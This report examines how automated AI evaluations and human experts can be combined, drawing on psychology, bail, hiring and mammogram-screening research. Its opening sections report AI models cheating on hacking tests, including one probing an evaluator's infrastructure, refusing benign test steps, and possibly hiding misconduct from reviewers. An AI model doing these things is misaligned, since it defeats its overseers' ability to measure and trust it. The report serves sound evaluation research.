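# Combining Automated AI Evaluations with Human Expert Judgment

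## What automated evaluations and experts each contribute

AI developers and government institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and bad conduct, such as deceiving users. Much of this testing uses automated evaluations, which software runs and scores without a person judging individual results. The alternative is expert judgment, a verdict that a qualified person reaches by weighing the evidence without a fixed formula. Automated evaluations are cheap and apply one standard to every model. Experts are slow and expensive, but they can notice things that the makers of a test never thought to measure. Using both often works no better than using the stronger one alone, in large part because of how people combine the two verdicts.

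Public bodies from nine countries and the European Union predict that new outside evaluators will probably start with automated tests (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says these tests are most useful when time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

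### From task to score

Tests of hacking ability clearly illustrate what automated evaluations and experts each contribute. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from professional-level "capture the flag" competitions. Each challenge has a short secret text, the flag, inside a simulated computer system, and the intended way to reach it is to find and exploit a security weakness. For a worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran the whole set ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. Their team came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart and several research groups.

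At the start of an attempt, the model receives a task description and access to a container, an isolated software environment, with a command line and a Python interpreter. The model writes a command, which runs inside the container, then reads the result and writes the next one. It continues until it finds the flag, gives up or uses up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Software records every step in a transcript. The grader, the part of an automated evaluation that scores each output, compares the submitted text with the true flag and returns pass or fail. The model's score is the share of passes.

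A text comparison can check a flag but not an open-ended answer, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment. For open-ended answers, evaluators use a classifier or a second AI model that applies a rubric, a written scoring guide. Both kinds of grader make errors. RAND, a US research institute, reports that AI graders are biased and diverge from expert graders, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

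Developers can rely heavily on the resulting score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes choosing tasks that represent a dangerous ability and setting in advance the score at which misuse becomes possible. If a model stays below that score, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards. A wrongly low score is the dangerous error here, because it could lead the developer to leave out safeguards the model needs.

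### What experts do instead

Dubois and colleagues ran into this error. The Cybench scores were lower than they expected, so they read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the model had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. The grader had applied its rule correctly, since there was no flag. But the zero meant that the model would not do the task, and a threshold argument depends on whether it could. Someone who persuades the model not to refuse may find that it can do the task.

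The team next tried to find out how common this was. Searching for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few cases, because models refuse in varied language. The team then defined four categories, from earnest effort to persistent refusal, and had an AI model sort the transcripts. The model matched the human labels 99.0% of the time. That is a good result for a fairly objective question, but the labels came from the research team, so the figure measures agreement with the people who wrote the categories. The example still shows how people can identify a behaviour and software can then measure how often it occurs.

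Reading transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. A flag obtained in these ways still matches the answer key. In one task that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. AISI staff review transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish. NIST (2025) points out that loopholes also penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

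Experts can also check whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent and must follow a written company policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, had AI judges re-mark the transcripts, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in half of the tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

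Nearly all of the doubling comes from dropping tasks that models almost never passed. The two averages imply a pass rate of only about 1.6% on the discarded tasks, which is what one would expect if their answer keys were wrong. But a search that starts from failures finds faults that lower scores and is unlikely to find those that raise them.

The same team then asked whether even the valid tasks predicted good conduct. Real customers push for exceptions to the rules, but only some of the simulated customers did. On the 13 valid tasks with a pushy customer, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and break the policy, although the two models had roughly equal scores. Refining the original score would not have revealed this difference, because the score did not measure it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns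 that the decision to automate tends to lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can easily score.

Experts can also probe the model directly, changing their approach as they learn how it responds. Shah and colleagues want expert "red teams" to attack a model's safeguards in this way, with full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Similarly, the value of pairing a grader with an expert depends on their missing different things.

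All of this takes time, and rare behaviour takes even longer to find. Suppose a model cheats in one transcript out of 200. An expert who reads 50 transcripts at random has a 78% chance of seeing no cheating. NIST therefore considers that spot checks may be inadequate for infrequent behaviour, but a large testing programme produces too many transcripts for experts to read them all.

### Five ways of combining them

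Arrangements differ in who sees what, and in whose verdict stands.

- *Independent parallel verdicts.* Grader and expert judge the same transcript, and neither verdict is available to the other judge until both are on record. Keeping them apart like this is blinding. A rule then merges the two, for example "flag the transcript if either judge flags it".
- *Advice shown to the expert.* The expert sees the grader's score, and perhaps its reasons, before deciding. The hazard is anchoring, the pull of an opinion already seen on a judgment made afterwards.
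- *Routing.* A rule decides case by case whether the AI or a person gives the verdict, for example by the AI's confidence.
- *Override.* The automated verdict stands unless a person replaces it with their own.
- *Arbitration.* Two judges disagree, and a further person or panel settles the matter.

Real procedures mix these approaches. Petri, a set of automated conduct tests from the AI developer Anthropic, uses one AI model to simulate situations for the model under test and another to score the conversations. People then review the most concerning transcripts. This selective form of human review is close to routing. It saves a lot of reading, but reviewers never see a harmful conversation that received a mild score. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to also sample unflagged cases, because otherwise they can't tell how many problems the software misses.

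Evaluators differ on whether the second judge should know the first verdict. In NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI reviewers looked for cheating. Their instructions included the original score because they also had to mark the cases in which cheating had directly produced a successful solution. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the official result from their AI judges, who had to decide independently whether the answer deserved a pass. Withholding the result is the better design when the goal is a second opinion on the verdict itself. Dubois and colleagues recommend the same for human raters, who should ideally know neither the software's output nor the result the researchers hope for.

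### How each side can degrade the other

Combining automated evaluations with expert judgment can weaken either one. Experts may drift towards the automated score. An expert who knows that the grader passed a transcript may read it less closely or resolve a doubtful point in the grader's favour. The expert's verdict then partly repeats information the evaluator already had. The same drift happens to second readers of mammograms who can see the first opinion, and to radiologists who work with AI advice.

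Automated scores lose their consistency when experts correct them ad hoc. Suppose two models each pass 60 out of 100 tasks, and the grader wrongly fails each of them on 8 more. If an expert reviews only the first model's failures and corrects the 8 errors, the published scores will be 68 and 60. The models will look unequal even though they performed equally well and every correction was right. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the faulty tasks for all 13 of their models at once. In their guidance, members of the International Network likewise recommend using identical criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, and recording each change to the procedure with its reason and its effect on the results.

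### A thousand transcripts

Evaluators need a reference standard to measure how much a second judge adds. This is the answer they treat as correct when they measure the accuracy of graders and experts. In a capture-the-flag task, the reference standard is the flag. For a quality such as harmfulness, it is usually the pooled verdict of several people, who will disagree. If those people saw the grader's output before judging, the grader will look more accurate than it is.

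Two rates measure each judge against the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of true problems the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, and the grader and the expert each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Working alone, each correctly flags 80 of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

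Now suppose the judges' errors are independent, meaning that within both the harmful and the harmless transcripts, an error by one judge doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Both miss a harmful transcript with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so if one flag is enough, they find 96 of the 100. Neither flags a harmless transcript with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the same rule produces about 88 false alarms. If both must flag, they find 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 harmful transcripts, with about 2 false alarms.

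Finally, let the expert copy the grader on a random half of the transcripts and judge the other half independently.

| Rule for flagging | Harmful transcripts found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80 | 45 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 96 | 88 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64 | 2 |
| Either may flag, expert copies half | 88 | 66 |
| Both must flag, expert copies half | 72 | 24 |

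On the copied half, the second judge adds no detections, and the pair finds 40 of 50. On the other half, the pair finds 48 of 50. The total is 88, so half of the 16 extra detections are lost. The stricter rule also performs worse, because the expert now confirms the grader's false alarms on the copied half, and about 24 false alarms pass instead of 2.

The expert's own record would show none of this, because the grader is exactly as accurate as the expert and copying it leaves the expert's sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.95. Agreement between the two rises from 88% to 94%, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the review process had improved.

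Assuming that the expert's and the grader's errors are independent is optimistic even without copying, because a well-disguised harmful transcript is likely to fool both. If the expert missed exactly the same 20 transcripts as the grader, the "either may flag" rule would find 80, no more than the grader would find alone.

### The largest possible gain

The goal of combining people and AI is complementarity, which means that together they are more accurate than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities that limit complementarity "opportunity" and "risk". Opportunity is the share of items where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and risk is the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong.

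Write O for opportunity, R for risk and B for the share of items that both get right. The human's accuracy is B + O and the AI's is B + R. Now imagine a perfect chooser, who always picks the correct verdict when at least one of the two is correct. Its accuracy is B + O + R. The gain over the better judge is therefore

(B + O + R) − max(B + O, B + R) = min(O, R),

the smaller of opportunity and risk. If an expert alone is right on 3% of items and the grader alone on 20%, no method of choosing between their verdicts can beat the grader by more than 3 percentage points. A large number of disagreements is therefore no proof that a large improvement is available.

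In the example with independent errors, each judge is right on 93.5% of the transcripts, opportunity and risk are both about 5.9%, and a perfect chooser would reach 99.4%. When the expert copies half the time, opportunity and risk both fall to 2.9%, and a perfect chooser would reach 96.4%. Shi and colleagues derive the general rule that, if each judge's accuracy stays fixed, any increase in the overlap of their errors reduces opportunity and risk by the same amount.

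People who choose between two judges' verdicts are far from perfect, and they improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. The independent judges in the example disagree on about 118 transcripts. Settling those disagreements by coin toss leaves accuracy at 93.5%, the same as each judge alone, while settling 70% of them correctly raises it to 95.9%.

The formula weights all errors equally, which makes it unsuitable for some purposes. The "either may flag" rule has an accuracy of 90.8%, lower than a single judge's, because it adds more false alarms than detections. "Both must flag" scores 96.2% but misses 36 harmful transcripts. An evaluator who fears a missed danger more than an hour of wasted reading would still choose "either may flag", but would have to state that preference before anyone could say which rule was better.

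## Clinical judgment against statistical prediction

Psychologists have studied for more than seventy years whether experts improve on predictions made by fixed rules. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, a trained professional weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table converts the facts into a forecast, so the same facts always produce the same forecast.

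Meehl separated collecting information from combining it, and his labels "clinical" and "statistical" describe only the combining. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is hostile, rated from 1 to 5, can go into a formula, and a clinician can reach a conclusion from a machine-scored test by intuition. So a formula's better predictions don't show whether experts are good observers. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main rules for a fair comparison. Both methods must use exactly the same data, and researchers must make sure that the formula does more than fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it, usually by testing it on new ones.

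Clinical judgment and statistical prediction can conflict in ways that force a choice. If a formula predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and an interviewer predicts that he won't, the parole board cannot act on both. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with showing that this problem was real. Some clinicians thought it was artificial because they believed a sensible person would use both methods.

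Dawes and colleagues describe a study with a typical result, in which Carroll and colleagues followed up parole decisions made in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. The board granted parole in 84.7% of 743 cases and departed from its interviewer's recommendation only once. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects and dangerousness, but no rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A formula reached 0.22 using three facts from the file: the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules. The interviewers also had access to this kind of background information.

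A correlation of 0.22 is weak. Much of what decides a parolee's future, such as which old friends he meets in his first days out, has not happened when the board makes its forecast, so even the formula, which predicted best, could not predict well.

### Why consistency matters so much

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, isolated one source of the formula's advantage. He used data Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality test.

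For each psychologist, Goldberg then calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. He didn't use the true diagnoses at this stage, so the resulting model reflected only the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores. 86% of the models matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

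The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on Monday and Thursday, and such random variation can only lower accuracy. A weighted sum removes it. But the sum also discards any valid insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum, such as the knowledge that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low. Goldberg used an equation from earlier research to compare the two effects:

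accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All the terms are correlations. Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and G how well these two sums agree. C compares what is left of the diagnoses and of the ratings once the sums have been taken out, so it measures the judge's valid insight beyond any weighted sum. Subtracting one line from the other gives

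model − judge = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

By Goldberg's averages for the 29 psychologists, departing from their own usual weights lowered their accuracy by 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072, and extra insight raised it by 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The model is therefore more accurate by about 0.03, in line with the accuracies Goldberg measured, 0.31 for the average model and 0.28 for the average psychologist.

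Pooling the psychologists' ratings reversed the result. Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which cancelled most of the random variation and kept the insights that the psychologists shared. The accuracy lost to inconsistency fell to 0.036, and the accuracy gained from insight rose to 0.052. A panel can therefore beat a model of itself: the pooled rating had an accuracy of 0.35, against 0.33 for its model. The panel also beat the average model of a single psychologist, but this method requires 29 people to read every case.

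A simple formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, while the most accurate psychologist reached 0.39. But researchers had derived that formula from known diagnoses, and Goldberg intended his own method for situations in which nobody knows the outcomes, as is often the case in AI testing. An evaluator who has no record of which models later caused harm can still write down how experts weigh the evidence and apply those weights uniformly. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if the judges share a misconception, a model of the judges will reproduce it. An AI grader that imitates expert labels carries the same risk.

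### How large the advantage is

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and clinicians were clearly better in 8. The type of task, the judges' profession and their experience made little difference, but clinicians did relatively worse when their information included an interview. An interview adds facts, but also vivid impressions that a clinician may weigh too heavily.

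Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies, which yielded 92 comparisons between clinical and statistical prediction. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons that passed the strictest selection, though the figure is often quoted without the number of comparisons behind it. It is a relative gain, roughly the difference between 47 and 53 correct predictions out of 100. For violent or criminal behaviour the advantage was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

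The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared a formula with experts who had roughly the same information about the applicants, or more. The table shows the average correlation between forecast and outcome.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgment |
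|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas' correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. Squaring the correlations shows that formulas account for about 19% of the variation in performance and experts' predictions for about 8%. These experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formulas used.

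In 24 of the 25 samples, the formula's raw correlation was higher than the experts'. In the exception, faculty members predicted the later success of 38 students much better than the formula did. But raw correlations overstate the accuracy of a formula that researchers have fitted to the same cases. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform it on either.

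Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the reviews behind the belief that structured methods predict offending better than unaided judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of unaided judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's later preregistered analysis, which included only direct comparisons and covered 31 studies and 45,673 judgments of risk. As in the earlier reviews, the total scores of risk assessment tools predicted violence and other offending significantly better than unaided judgment.

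### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor is very likely to go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does, but a friend knows that the professor broke his leg on Thursday. The friend should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

The example works because anyone can verify the fact and its effect on the outcome is close to certain. Few reasons for an override are as good. A clinician who feels that a patient is "different from the others" can't point to a checkable fact or a known effect on the outcome, and can feel this way about a great many patients. Meehl therefore thought that clinicians should overrule the formula only rarely.

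Simple arithmetic supports him. Overrides raise accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, so with a yes-or-no verdict, the formula must be wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If an automated grader is right on 93.5% of transcripts, as in the example of a thousand transcripts above, an expert must pick out a group of transcripts in which the grader's error rate is nearly eight times its average. A confirmed broken leg is enough to do that, but a general sense of unease probably isn't.

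Robyn Dawes looked for "broken legs", unusual facts that justify overriding a statistical prediction, among applicants to the psychology graduate programme at the University of Oregon. His earlier research had shown that a cut-off score from grades and test results could remove 55% of the applicants the admissions committee would later reject, without losing anyone it would accept. The following year, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly passed on those below it who seemed to have some special strength. As Dawes and colleagues recount, nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a realistic chance of admission. Their strengths were real but not rare enough to decide the case, because for each of them there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength and better marks.

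### What happens when people overrule a formula

In two early experiments, researchers gave people a good rule and let them depart from it. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award from past seasons. They told everyone, truthfully, that the candidate whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Both experts and novices averaged fewer, and the experts did worse than the novices, apparently because they used the rule less often. In Goldberg's 1968 study, psychologists who knew a simple diagnostic rule also made less valid judgments than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this arrangement in only a few settings.

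*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into three groups by predicted suitability, but managers could still hire whom they liked. New hires stayed about 15% longer once the companies used the test. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had mainly been acting on useful private knowledge, the opposite should have happened. However, the companies did not assign discretion at random, and managers may care about qualities other than how long a worker stays.

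Bail decisions are harder to evaluate. If a judge overrules a risk score and releases a defendant, the judge soon finds out whether that person misbehaves. If the judge detains the defendant instead, nobody learns what would have happened. The Pennsylvania parole study had the same problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed it by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Because the judges faced similar defendants but released different shares of them, the researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

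They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

Some widely used tools for assessing offenders let a probation officer or psychologist set a higher or lower risk level than the score indicates. *The Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) examined such adjustments in Ontario. Assessors mainly used them to raise the risk level, especially for sexual offenders, and the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Raising the level is the safe choice for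 assessors, who will take the blame if a released offender commits a new crime but not if an offender is restricted unnecessarily. An AI safety reviewer may feel similar pressure to flag a doubtful transcript, or pressure not to flag it if doing so would delay a product.

If an organisation concludes from the bail study that it should reserve overrides for its best 10% of experts, it will need many cases to identify them. Someone whose overrides are no better than coin tosses has a one in four chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right. With 100 overrides, the chance of getting at least 60 right falls to about 3%. An organisation can build a record of each expert's accuracy only if it logs every override with its reason and later finds out whether it was right. Panels that arbitrate between two readers of a mammogram need the same kind of record.

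### Objections and replies

Clinicians have long complained that the comparisons denied them information they normally use, and Meehl's rule of equal data does exclude things a doctor would learn at the bedside. But many studies broke the rule by giving clinicians extra information. Dawes and colleagues list research on parole, graduate admissions, military training and heart disease in which the formula predicted more accurately even though the clinicians had all of its data and more.

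They also report exceptions, mainly in medicine. In one intensive care unit, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. This result shows that extra information can outweigh the inconsistency of human judgment, but not that the specialist combined the information well, because a formula using the same bedside findings might have done better still. A later version of the scoring system was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

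The intensive care case resembles some AI tests. A program that compares a submitted flag with the answer key checks one short text, while an expert who reads the transcript sees every command that led to it. The expert therefore has far more information, and nothing in the research since 1954 suggests that the expert should defer to the program. The expert loses this advantage when an AI grader has read the same transcript under the same instructions.

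Some critics also point to the 65 near ties in Grove and colleagues' review. If clinicians do about as well as formulas in almost half of the studies, perhaps the evidence favours formulas less strongly than people think. The usual reply is that a formula costs far less, so it is the better choice when the two perform about equally well. Goldberg adds that an expert whose judgments have been turned into a formula is free to do other work.

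That reply is convincing if an organisation must pick one method. An AI evaluator can use both, and the possible gain then depends on how much their errors overlap, which counts of wins and ties don't measure. The term C in Goldberg's equation gives some indication, because it measures valid insight outside the weighted sum. According to Kuncel and colleagues, later research typically finds that C is zero or very small. An expert therefore seems to add little when working from the same scores as the formula. C can't measure what an expert might add from information that nobody has scored.

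For AI testing, the strongest objection to formulas is that they fail when conditions change. Kuncel and colleagues give three replies. They know of no evidence that this happens in hiring, where the main components of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades. Inaccurate weights also do little harm to a weighted sum's predictions, provided no weight changes from positive to negative. If conditions do change, an expert can revise the weights, and the revised formula will still predict better than the expert's case-by-case judgment. Dawes and colleagues add that statisticians can update a formula systematically as results come in, whereas few clinicians check their forecasts years later.

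Two of these replies weaken when the subject is an AI model. Developers release new models every few months, so evaluators can't rely on decades of stability. The relationship between a measure and what it predicts can also reverse. Fewer flagged transcripts normally indicate a better-behaved model, but if a new model is better at hiding its misconduct, a drop in flags could be a bad sign, and a rule that rewards low counts would reward concealment. A person has to notice that the meaning of the count has changed. The third reply still holds. Once someone has noticed the change, it is safer to rewrite the rule and apply it to every model than to correct individual scores by intuition.

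Many AI graders also differ from the formulas in this research. Psychologists usually fitted their formulas to known outcomes, and a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An AI model that applies a rubric reads free text, may give different marks on different runs, and often has no outcomes to learn from. In Meehl's terms, it is closer to a clinician than to a table. The evidence for formulas therefore supports fixed rules for combining scores much more directly than it supports trusting an AI grader over an expert.

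### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts do have excellent intuition. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed danger before they could explain it, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident professionals. The two psychologists looked for where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

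Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure in an irregular environment. The same professional may be skilled at one task and have no skill at a related one.

The quality of AI safety experts' intuition is therefore likely to vary from task to task. Someone who reads hacking transcripts for signs of cheating is in a fairly good position to develop reliable intuition, because the cues are concrete, such as a command that searches the internet for a solution, and system logs can often confirm a suspicion within minutes. New models behave differently, though, so the reader has to keep updating this skill. An expert who judges whether a model's plan for a laboratory experiment would work has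 years of relevant training in biology or chemistry, but will seldom see anyone carry out the plan.

Forecasts of whether a model will cause serious harm after release meet neither condition well. Catastrophes are rare, each new model differs from the last, and the outcome may arrive long after the forecast, if at all. Precautions also make it harder to learn from outcomes. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study of violence on a psychiatric ward in which staff may have prevented the attacks they predicted, which would have made correct forecasts look wrong. Similarly, a developer who adds safeguards after an expert's warning will not learn whether the warning was right.

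Organisations can create some of the missing feedback. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and immediately shows the screener whether they caught one. Evaluators could likewise add transcripts with known problems to an expert's normal workload. This would train and measure the expert's ability to spot the kinds of problems that someone already knows how to plant, but it would help much less with judgments about unfamiliar dangers.

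### Experts as observers

Meehl's separation of collecting from combining suggests a different job for the expert. In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists looked at slides of patients' tissue, rated nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined the features in their heads.

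Dawes and colleagues therefore want experts' impressions to go into the formula as variables. Even a general impression, such as how much an interviewer likes a candidate, can be its own variable, and researchers can then test whether it predicts anything. The formula doesn't need precise weights. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police. Experts rated the available bullets on separate qualities, including stopping power and severity of injury, and the final choice came from weighting those qualities equally. Equal weights are useful when there are too few outcomes to estimate better ones, as is normally the case for dangerous AI behaviour.

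An expert's overall verdict can also be one of the inputs. Blattberg and Hoch studied business forecasts in which managers had information that the statistical model lacked. They recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight, which uses the manager's private knowledge but doesn't let the manager ignore the model on a given day.

The evidence on violence risk supports giving experts somewhat more discretion. In structured professional judgment, an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then chooses a final risk level without a formula. Palo Alto University cites Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies, in which these final judgments predicted about as well as purely statistical tools. Overrides of statistical scores, by contrast, have a poor record. One plausible reason for the difference is that the assessor must consider every listed factor before giving a verdict, whereas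 a person who overrules a score can act on a single impression. Studies by the designers of risk tools tend to report much better results than independent studies, so figures for either kind of tool may be inflated.

For AI evaluations, this suggests having experts score what they observe before anyone combines the scores. To test whether a model deceives users, for example, experts could mark each transcript from 0 to 2 on several questions, such as whether the model stated something it had evidence against, whether it hid an action, and whether it kept up the falsehood when challenged. They would do this without seeing the automated grader's result. A rule written before testing begins would add their marks to the grader's score and set the total at which a transcript counts as deceptive.

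The form should also have space for a "broken leg", a fact that no question covers and that could change the result on its own. The expert would describe the fact and cite the transcript lines that prove it, and a second person would check them. The rule would state in advance what happens when an entry is confirmed, such as suspending the score and searching every model's transcripts for the same behaviour. If the behaviour turns up again, the next version of the form would include a question about it.

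## Second readers of mammograms who can see the first opinion

In many European countries, two readers examine every screening mammogram for signs of cancer. Most readers are radiologists, though in England specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians also read mammograms. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some screening services let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others don't, so comparing their records shows how seeing one expert's decision affects the next expert's.

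A radiologist who has read a colleague's report tends to repeat its mistakes, whether the colleague missed an abnormality or made too much of a harmless one. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, trace the name for this, "alliterative error", to a 1967 monograph by Smith on errors in radiology. Smith chose the name because one radiologist repeats another's mistake much as alliteration repeats a sound.

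The earlier report can be years old. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a January 2026 review, describes a 43-year-old woman with calcium deposits in her breast that a radiologist interpreted as benign in 2015. In 2020, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found cancer confined to the milk ducts. A single case can't show whether the 2015 report delayed the diagnosis or the deposits had simply changed. Measuring how much a first opinion influences the second reader requires many cases, read both with and without it.

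### A million English mammograms

Cooper and colleagues used the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres, collected for a trial that ran from 2012 to 2014. The first reader chose in the software whether the second could see the first opinion or, if blinded, only the word "Entered". The second reader could change this setting. Second readers were blinded for 34.2% of the women. At every centre, a third reader or a small group arbitrated when the two readers disagreed.

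If second readers copy the first opinion, they should disagree with it more often when they can't see it. The two readers disagreed on 3.57% of women when the second was blinded and 3.37% when not. The gap looks small because most women show no sign of cancer and both readers clear them. Among women the first reader recalled, the readers disagreed on 38.6% with blinding and 33.0% without.

Cooper and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres. For a woman attending her first screening, second readers agreed with the first reader's decision to recall her 69.8% of the time when they were blinded to it and 74.7% of the time when they could see it. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her in 2.33% of cases with blinding and 2.32% without.

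So second readers appear to have copied recalls but not all-clears. One plausible reason is that they fear blame for dismissing a colleague's suspicion that turns out to be cancer. A recall is also more informative than an all-clear, because first readers clear about 95% of women.

The next table gives the raw results per 1,000 women. The figures for both readers recalling follow from the other published numbers.

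| Per 1,000 women screened | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Second reader recalled | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Both readers recalled | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Readers disagreed | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancer found | 8.8 | 8.6 |

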